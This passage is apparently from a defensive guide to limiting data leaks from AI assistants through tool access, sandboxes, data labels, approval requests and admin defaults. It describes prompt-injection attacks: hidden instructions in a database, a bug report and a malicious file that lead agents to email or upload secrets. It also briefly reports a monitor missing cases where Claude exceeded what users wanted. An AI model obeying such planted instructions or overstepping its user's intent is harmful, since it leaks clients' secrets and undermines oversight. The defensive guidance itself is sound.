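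Labels can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction hidden in the applicant database ended up in the request the coordinating agent wrote for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the data to an outsider as well as to the colleague. The lawyer's pasted note carries the same risk.

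Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with their extension. The extension made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest of the five models they tried.

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a long job can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the entire plan before any tool runs. If a plan would disconnect a company computer without the required approval, the software shows the model where the plan goes wrong and prompts it for a new one.

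*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT, using a confidential contract comparison as an example. The main agent writes a program to compare the contracts without seeing them. A compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any program that could pass the contracts' contents to an outside service. A separate trusted model, which can run on the firm's own computers, reads the contracts and summarises the changes. The result appears on the user's screen, while the agent receives only a placeholder.

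They tested the system on a small software project with a folder of secrets. No secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a task-completion rate of 99.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 had 90.0%. Without the protection, Sonnet leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. The project had only 12 ordinary user tasks, so the test is limited evidence of how the system would handle the variety of work in a law firm.

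Some protections require far more text processing than others. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as much text processing as an unprotected agent needs. A version of FIDES added 29.6 times as much, because it sent the full history back to the main model at every step.

### Products that use data labels

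Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. A hidden instruction in one report tells the agent to open a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The framework lets the agent open the file but labels its contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the post even though the model follows the instruction.

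GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, also has experimental support. It covers selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and no other MCP servers.

Both depend on accurate labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Agent Framework, the software treats its output as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. GitHub's server labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, even if an employee pasted in a customer's bug report. One of Microsoft's sample policies lets an agent send any message if everything it has read in the session is trusted. This stops an attacker from causing a leak but does not stop the agent from sending a file to the wrong person by mistake.

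These tools are for people who build agents. A law firm would have to commission its own contract assistant to use them, but it can turn on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT today.

### Asking a person to approve each action

An assistant can keep all its tools if the software runs each risky call only after the user approves it. The assistant stays nearly as useful, but the protection weakens when the user approves calls without checking them carefully.

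A request such as "Allow the assistant to use email?" gives the lawyer nothing to judge. To make a real decision, the lawyer needs to see:

- the recipient's full address, and whether that person is on the deal team
- the exact text and attachments
- which files the content came from, and whether an outsider wrote any of them
- whether anyone can undo the action.

Data labels can supply some of this. Microsoft says a request could show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to something they couldn't read before. For now, the requests in Agent Framework are simpler. They name the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft calls them "coarse".

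Even a clear request does little if people stop reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding assistant approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole job.

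Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives better evidence of fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. This may explain the low refusal rates, but it doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

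Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

An organisation should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only for decisions the user is able to make. A lawyer can tell whether an email is going to the right person but probably can't judge a line of code. Anthropic advises administrators of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to set a fixed boundary that is always on, because users may not understand the commands they would be approving.

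### Using a sandbox to reduce the number of requests

A sandbox is an isolated area in which an assistant can work without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code. The operating system lets Claude change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a permission request only when Claude tries to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut these requests by 84%.

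An assistant needs limits on both its network connection and its file access. It could send out any secret file it can read if the connection were open, and it could change the settings that restrict the connection if it had free access to the computer's files.

A sandbox can still leak data through a service it allows. Claude Cowork, for example, has to connect to Anthropic's servers, and outside researchers showed that a malicious file could get it to upload a user's documents there, into an attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that use anyone else's account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out a similar problem with email, which is that a sandbox that permits it can't separate harmless messages from ones that contain a secret. Data labels can identify the messages that contain secrets, so they work well alongside a sandbox.

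Sandboxes also need upkeep, since someone has to configure each new tool. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this by having a model review the assistant's actions in place of the user. In the test with paid testers, it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, as of March 2026, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

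In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small firm that relies on its staff to approve each action should check that Claude still asks for their approval.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Security gained | Usefulness kept | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions | High, if the open session's questions reveal nothing | Good for a few outside questions, poor for research that depends on the secret | A few minutes each time, with no new software |
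| One-way switch | High for secrets, but web text can still distort the answer | Good, though the assistant can't go back online | Someone has to build the switch into the product |
| Data labels | High, if every source has the right label | Good for predictable tasks, poor when the plan has to change | The most: labels and policies for every tool, and regular upkeep |
| Human approval | Low for frequent requests, better for a few clear ones | Almost everything | Little to set up, but constant attention afterwards |

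Most organisations should start with two sessions, because staff can do this with their existing products. The one-way switch is worth building for people who regularly need a lot of public material alongside confidential files. Data labels make sense for a company that builds its own agents and runs the same kind of task thousands of times, since the work of writing the policies is spread over many runs.

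Human approval is too weak to be the only protection for valuable secrets, but it works well for a final step that happens a few times a day. The lawyer can research the regulation in an open session, compare the contracts in a closed one, and then read the reply to the other side before sending it.

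## Choosing and maintaining a default for each workflow

Splitting the contract review between two sessions protects the client only if the lawyer starts the second with its outbound tools off, and a busy lawyer will sometimes forget. The firm can reduce that risk by choosing a default posture, the tool access a workflow has unless someone makes an exception, for contract reviews.

### Three default postures

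- Open with exceptions blocked: the assistant can use every tool except those the organisation has turned off.
- Closed with listed exceptions: the assistant can use only the tools, sites and recipients on a list.
- Fully closed: the assistant has no outbound tools. The user supplies the files and reads the answer in the chat.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers a similar choice for the network access of its sandboxes. Docker's *Policies* lists three settings, called Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced blocks everything except a starting list that includes AI providers, software libraries and common cloud services. Locked Down blocks even the AI provider, so a coding agent that uses a cloud model can't work until someone allows that connection. An online chatbot can't be restricted that much because it has to send the conversation to its provider.

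Open and closed postures differ mainly in what happens when an administrator overlooks a tool. An open posture leaves the tool working, so it may leak data without anyone noticing, while a closed posture blocks it, and whoever needs it will probably complain the same day.

### Why the default matters more than the options

A restriction that is on by default protects everyone on the team, including people who join later and people who wouldn't have known about it or turned it on before opening the file.

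The default also determines who has to argue for a change. If browsing is on for the deal team, someone in security has to persuade the lawyers to give it up. If browsing is off, a lawyer who wants it has to say which site they need and why.

Vendors choose their defaults without knowing which teams handle secrets. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that lets Gemini, Google's assistant, draw on a user's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. Google recommends leaving all four sources on for the best performance. That is reasonable advice for most offices, but a firm with a price memo in Drive also has to consider confidentiality.

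A vendor can ask customers to choose their own default. Docker prompts people to pick a preset the first time they run a sandbox interactively. It keeps using that preset without asking again, even after a reinstallation, so an early choice of "Open" can last for years.

### Where to set a default, and which setting wins

An organisation can set a default for everyone, for a role such as the deal team, for a workflow, or for a single session. A workflow setting fits the risk best, because the same lawyer may review a confidential contract and research a public market on the same day.

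Coding products come closest to offering a separate default for each workflow. In Codex's cloud version, each environment has its own internet setting, and GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes one for each code repository. Chat products rarely have an equivalent. Claude Cowork, for example, lets users organise their work into projects, but administrators can't set separate controls for each project. A firm can come close by creating a role for the deal team, but the role's settings then apply to everything those lawyers do.

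Settings at different levels can conflict, and products resolve the conflicts differently.

| Product | Conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | The organisation turns a feature off, but a role grants it | Off |
| Claude Enterprise | One of a member's roles grants a feature and another doesn't | On |
| Claude Enterprise connectors | The organisation requires approval, but a role allows the action without it | Approval required |
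| ChatGPT Enterprise | One ordinary role turns a feature on and another turns it off | On, with conflicting advice about web search |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | An ordinary role grants a feature that a Lockdown Mode role restricts | Restricted |
| Codex network rules | One rule allows a site and another denies it | Denied |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The administrator turns web search off, but a user wants it on | Off |
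| Gemini in Google Workspace | A group and a department have different settings | The group's setting applies |

The second row is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains that permissions from different roles add up, so one role can't remove what another grants. If the firm gives all staff a role with web search and gives the deal team a second role without it, the deal team can still search. To prevent this, the firm has to take web search out of the shared role and grant it separately to everyone else.

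These custom roles also apply only to members whose account type is "Custom". A senior partner who holds the built-in Owner role gets that role's permissions directly, so the deal team's restrictions don't cover them.

When a ChatGPT member has several ordinary roles, permission to use a feature in one role also overrides a refusal in another, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* and *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*. But OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT search says that if any role turns web search off, the member can't use it. An administrator who needs search off for the deal team should turn it off in every role those lawyers have, then check from one of their accounts that it is off. Lockdown Mode avoids this problem because its restrictions override ordinary roles.

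Session settings depend on the user remembering them. Claude users can normally turn web search on or off in each chat, but Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* notes that the newer version of Claude, which combines chat and Cowork, has no such switch and searches whenever that would help. A user can ask Claude not to search, but software doesn't enforce that instruction. In July, Microsoft (2026) made Copilot's web setting a lasting preference that applies across a user's devices. This helps someone who turns search off and leaves it off, but someone who turns it on for a single question may forget to turn it off again.

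### What vendors switch on at first

The table compares the factory settings of several products. The last column shows why turning off one feature seldom closes every outbound channel.

| Feature | At first | Who can change it | What the switch leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud internet access | Off while the agent works | Whoever configures the environment, if their role allows it | Setup scripts, which have full internet access before the agent starts |
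| Codex on a user's computer | Network access for commands off, web search on but limited to stored results | The user, unless an administrator enforces a setting | Commands, web search and apps have separate controls |
| Claude web search on Team and Enterprise plans | Off | An owner, then members in each chat where the switch exists | Connectors and network access for code |
| Network access for code that Claude runs | On for approved software sources on personal plans, off for new Enterprise customers, unclear for Team | The user on personal plans, otherwise an owner | Web search, page fetching and connectors |
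| Claude connectors on Enterprise plans | Only those the organisation has added | Owners, and administrators with the right permission | Web search and network access for code |
| Web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | On, but off in the US Government Community Cloud | An administrator, then users where the administrator allows search | Copilot's other tools |
| Gemini's access to Workspace apps | On since general release in 2025 | An administrator | Other Google apps and non-Google apps, which have separate controls |

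Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* contradicts itself about Team plans. One passage says network access for code is off by default, and another says Claude can reach sites that supply software packages. Team customers should therefore check the actual setting.

Anthropic also warns that MCP connections still work when this network access is off. Rovo, Atlassian's workplace assistant, can search the web by default. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* warns that turning web access off may not block a connected tool.

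Google's switches mostly control what data reaches Gemini. Turning off Drive as a source for Workspace Intelligence stops Gemini from searching Drive on its own, which keeps a forgotten memo out of a session, but Gemini will still open a particular file if the user asks about it.

Default settings often depend on the plan a customer buys. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, is on by default for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers. The same defaults apply to the option to run Cowork on Anthropic's computers instead of the user's, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says apps and plugins are on by default in ChatGPT Business, whereas Enterprise and Edu administrators can control access by role. A ten-person law firm may hold secrets as valuable as a large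 firm's, but the plan it can afford may have looser defaults.

To fully close off a contract review in Claude, a small firm on the Team plan would have to check web search, network access for code, every connector, Cowork's built-in browser and Claude in Chrome. Only Enterprise plans have custom roles, so the firm can't restrict the deal team alone. It has to restrict everyone or trust the lawyers to choose the right settings for each session.

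### Labels that warn instead of blocking

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in February 2026 for a few features in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. The label on Codex's network setting comes with an explanation of what will change, what risks it may bring and when the access is appropriate. The user can still turn the feature on. Codex's full-access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approval requests, also has the label.

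OpenAI warns instead of blocking because it believes people who are comfortable with these risks should be able to decide for themselves, especially with their own private data. This argument is good for a programmer working on a personal website but weaker for the lawyer, who would be accepting the risk on the client's behalf.

A label also describes only the feature, so it looks the same whether the user has uploaded a public brochure or a price memo. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk "for general use". The feature may still be unsafe for the firm's most valuable secrets, so an administrator shouldn't loosen the deal team's settings just because a label has disappeared.

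Administrators can still use the labels as a list of features to check first. A label works best in an open workflow, where the organisation has already decided that users may choose.

### What organisations have set

Public evidence on the settings organisations choose comes mainly from individual cases, and it doesn't show how many organisations leave the factory settings alone.

The most detailed case is OpenAI's own use of Codex, which OpenAI (2026) described in May. Access is closed by default, with listed exceptions. Its engineers' agents can search only stored web pages. They can connect to expected sites, can't connect to blocked ones, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can't override the central requirements, but OpenAI can test different configurations with different teams. It also counts how often the network controls block a request or require approval, to find out where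 the settings need adjusting.

OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a reason to show that it works well under these limits, and its engineers can deal with a blocked connection better than most staff. A model called Auto-review can also grant some approvals in place of a person, so not every limit is deterministic. Still, the case shows that a company can do a lot of software work without giving its coding agents unrestricted internet access.

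A commenter on a Microsoft event page posted by Sarah_Gilbert (2025) said their organisation blocks web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Work mode, where Copilot can use company files, but allows it in Web mode and Copilot Chat. This is less restrictive than NEOMED's complete ban on web search.

### A procedure for choosing a default

The following procedure is a synthesis of the rules and evidence on outbound channels, not any organisation's actual practice. The person responsible for a workflow answers the questions in order:

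1. What sensitive data can the session reach? Count connected accounts, saved memories and open documents as well as uploaded files. If the answer is none, choose an open posture, block the connectors that would bring such data in, and stop. Any action that could do lasting harm still needs its own limit.
2. What untrusted content will enter? If an outsider could have written any of it, assume that a hidden instruction may control the assistant, and choose limits that ordinary software enforces. If not, mistakes and revealing search queries are still possible.
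3. Which outbound channel does the task need? If the user can take the finished answer from the chat, the task needs none. Choose a fully closed posture and stop.
4. Will a narrower channel do? Stored pages may replace live ones, and access to a single folder may replace access to a whole drive. If so, choose a closed posture and list the narrower channel as an exception.
5. Can someone do the open part in a separate session without the sensitive data? If so, keep the sensitive session closed. If not, the workflow needs a wider exception, and a break-even calculation can help to decide whether it is worth the risk.
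6. Who approves each exception, and when does it end? Until someone has answered both questions, keep the channel closed.

Starting with the data saves time, because much everyday work involves nothing sensitive and needs no further questions. The third question should come before the fourth because people often ask for the tool they are used to. A lawyer may say the contract review "needs email" when it only needs someone to send the finished comparison.

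Whoever would have to answer for a leak should approve exceptions. For the contract review, that is the partner in charge of the deal. The lawyer who wants the tool has an interest in saying yes, and the IT department can explain what a setting does but can't judge how much harm leaking the client's price would do. The partner can't waive the client's rights, and so can't approve a disclosure that the law or the contract forbids.

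A useful record of an exception lists the workflow, the tool, the permitted sites or recipients, the reason, the approver and the end date. A reasonable limit is the end of the project or 90 days, whichever comes first. The number of days is arbitrary, but it should be short enough that the approver still remembers the reason when the exception comes up for renewal.

### Six workflows

| Workflow | Sensitive data | Untrusted content | Default posture | Exceptions | Approver and end date |
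|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | Client files and the price memo | The other side's draft | Fully closed | None; the lawyer looks up outside facts in a separate session | Not needed |
| HR summary from internal files | Personnel records | Statements by the employees concerned | Closed with listed exceptions | Read access to one HR folder | Head of HR, until the case closes |
| Public market research | None | Nearly every web page | Open with exceptions blocked | Company connectors and memory blocked | The research manager, before anyone adds private data |
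| Code repair in a private repository | Source code, passwords and keys | Bug reports and outside software | Closed with listed exceptions | Downloads from named package sources | The repository's owner, until the repair is finished |
| Customer email with replies | Customer records | Every incoming message | Closed with listed exceptions | Replies to the sender, using only that customer's record | Head of customer service, for 90 days at a time |
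| Literature search on a secret invention | The unpublished idea | Papers and web pages | Fully closed | None; the researcher runs broad searches in a separate session | Not needed |

Only the HR staff handling the case are trusted, even if all the HR files look internal. An employee under investigation may have written one of the statements, so the assistant should treat that statement as untrusted. Even read access to one folder could bring an irrelevant medical note into the session. If the case involves only a few documents, uploading them by hand is safer and removes the need for an exception.

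Market research gets the loosest setting because the session holds no confidential data. That changes if an analyst pastes in an unannounced product plan to get a better comparison. The firm should therefore tell analysts which data requires a closed session, and block company connectors so that they can't bring that data in by accident.

Codex's cloud version suits code repair because it separates setup from the work. OpenAI explains that setup scripts can install software from the network and use the environment's passwords and keys. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless someone has turned on internet access. Many repairs can therefore run without internet access. If the agent has to download something later, the owner can start with an empty allowlist and add only the sites it needs. OpenAI's ready-made list is quicker to set up, but it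 includes sites where an attacker could receive data.

Customer email is the hardest of the six because the person who receives the reply may also be the attacker. Limiting replies to the original sender doesn't help if that sender tricks the assistant into including another customer's address in the reply. The software should check who the customer is and give the assistant only that customer's record. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes controls that limit what an app action will accept from ChatGPT's shared agents, and these could be used to restrict recipients. By default, a person must approve these agents' write actions, but an organisation that handles hundreds of emails a day should probably reserve approval for refunds, attachments and unusual requests.

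For the literature search, the researcher could look up a whole family of proteins instead of the one that matters, download the papers, and ask a closed session to pick out the relevant ones. The assistant then has more to read, but the search provider sees only an interest in the family. The laboratory can loosen the setting once it has published the invention.

A laboratory that uses Anthropic's Claude Science could easily leave this channel open, because the network allowlist doesn't cover the application's own literature searches. The application could still send out a query about the invention even with all network access for code turned off. Each member also manages the allowlist unless the organisation takes it over.

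### New features that arrive switched on

A vendor can loosen a default by adding a feature. In Claude Enterprise, an administrator can give a role all capabilities, all generally available ones or only selected ones. The first two options add new features automatically as Anthropic launches them, and "All capabilities" includes beta features and research previews. Roles that handle sensitive data should have only selected capabilities.

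ChatGPT administrators can similarly choose whether to enable all new actions in connected apps, only new read actions or none. They should disable new actions for the deal team, because even a read can send data to an outside service. This setting covers only actions OpenAI adds later and doesn't turn off any that are already on.

Some features are off by default, such as tasks triggered by an incoming email or other event in ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces. A vendor may also give customers time to decide. Before Gemini's connections to Gmail, Drive and other Workspace apps left beta testing in 2025, Google (2025) told administrators that the connections would be on by default and let them choose "off" in advance, though an administrator who missed the announcement would still have got them.

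When a vendor tightens a default, existing customers may keep the old one. Cassidy, a company that sells AI agents for office work, gives new customers limited internet access for code, but customers who joined before the setting existed keep the access they had. Anthropic likewise says that network access for code is off for *new* Enterprise organisations. A long-standing customer therefore can't rely on the current help page and has to check its own account settings.

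Google has made this checking easier. Its *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control centre, available on the Enterprise Standard and Plus plans, that brings together AI settings and usage reports. It also marks some future settings "Coming soon", so administrators can plan for them.

### Exceptions that pile up

Exceptions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed, because nobody complains about a tool that still works. This problem is worse when users get the combined permissions of all their roles. Suppose a lawyer joins a market research group for a month and gets live browsing through it. If nobody removes the lawyer from that group, browsing remains available when the lawyer returns to confidential work, even if the deal team's role doesn't include it.

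Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* recommends deciding, as part of the organisation-wide settings, how to handle the accounts of people who leave or change jobs. Administrators can remove those people's exceptions when they review the accounts. Claude's "View effective role" page helps because it shows everything a member with a custom role can use and which role grants it.

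The power to make exceptions also needs limits. A workspace owner in ChatGPT Enterprise can let group managers edit the roles assigned to their groups. If several groups share a role, one manager's change affects all of them. In Claude Enterprise, anyone allowed to manage identity and access settings can expand their own access. A firm should give these powers to very few people, and none of them should approve their own requests.

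Annoyed staff may move to unapproved tools if the firm keeps the list short by refusing every request. If most deals need the same exception, the default probably doesn't suit the work. The firm should add a narrow version of that exception to the default instead of approving it each time.

### Testing that a block works

A setting can appear correct on the administrator's screen and still have no effect. In June 2025, a commenter on a Microsoft event page reported that a new version of Copilot in the browser did not apply their organisation's policy and had web search on in Work mode. Copilot in Teams still applied the policy, so someone who tested only there would have missed the fault.

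An administrator should test the default in every version of the app that staff use, including browser, desktop and phone. They should use an ordinary member's account, because administrators may have wider access, and start a new session, because a change to Cowork's network settings doesn't affect sessions already running. Role changes can take up to 5 minutes to reach members in ChatGPT and up to 15 minutes in Claude, so a test straight after a change may give the wrong result.

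The test should use harmless data and cover each outbound channel separately. For example, the administrator can ask the assistant to search the web, open a page on the firm's own server, run code that requests the same page, and send a message through each connector. Codex also has a command that shows how a program behaves inside its sandbox. Repeating these tests after a major product update matters more than following a fixed schedule, because the results usually change with updates.

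### Logs

Teams can use logs to tell whether a block is stopping attacks or just getting in people's way. When the firewall blocks a request from GitHub's coding agent, the agent adds a warning to its proposed code change so the reviewer can see what the agent tried to reach. Repeated blocked requests for the same software library suggest a missing exception. A blocked request to an unknown site right after the agent reads a stranger's bug report deserves investigation.

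Some useful logging is off by default. Codex doesn't export its activity records unless someone turns that on. An organisation that runs Claude's desktop application through another company's cloud can export records to its own system, but Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* explains that these records leave out the content of messages and tool calls by default. An administrator could see that a search took place but not whether the query contained a client's name. Microsoft lets administrators audit the exact queries that Copilot sends to Bing, which makes such leaks much easier to find.

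Detailed logs create another copy of the secrets. OpenAI advises Codex customers not to record users' prompts unless their policy explicitly permits it, although the configuration it published for its own staff does record them. The law firm could log where the deal team's outbound requests go and what they contain, but leave out the text of the client's files. A blocked request may still contain the price the assistant tried to send, so only people cleared for the deal should be able to read the log.
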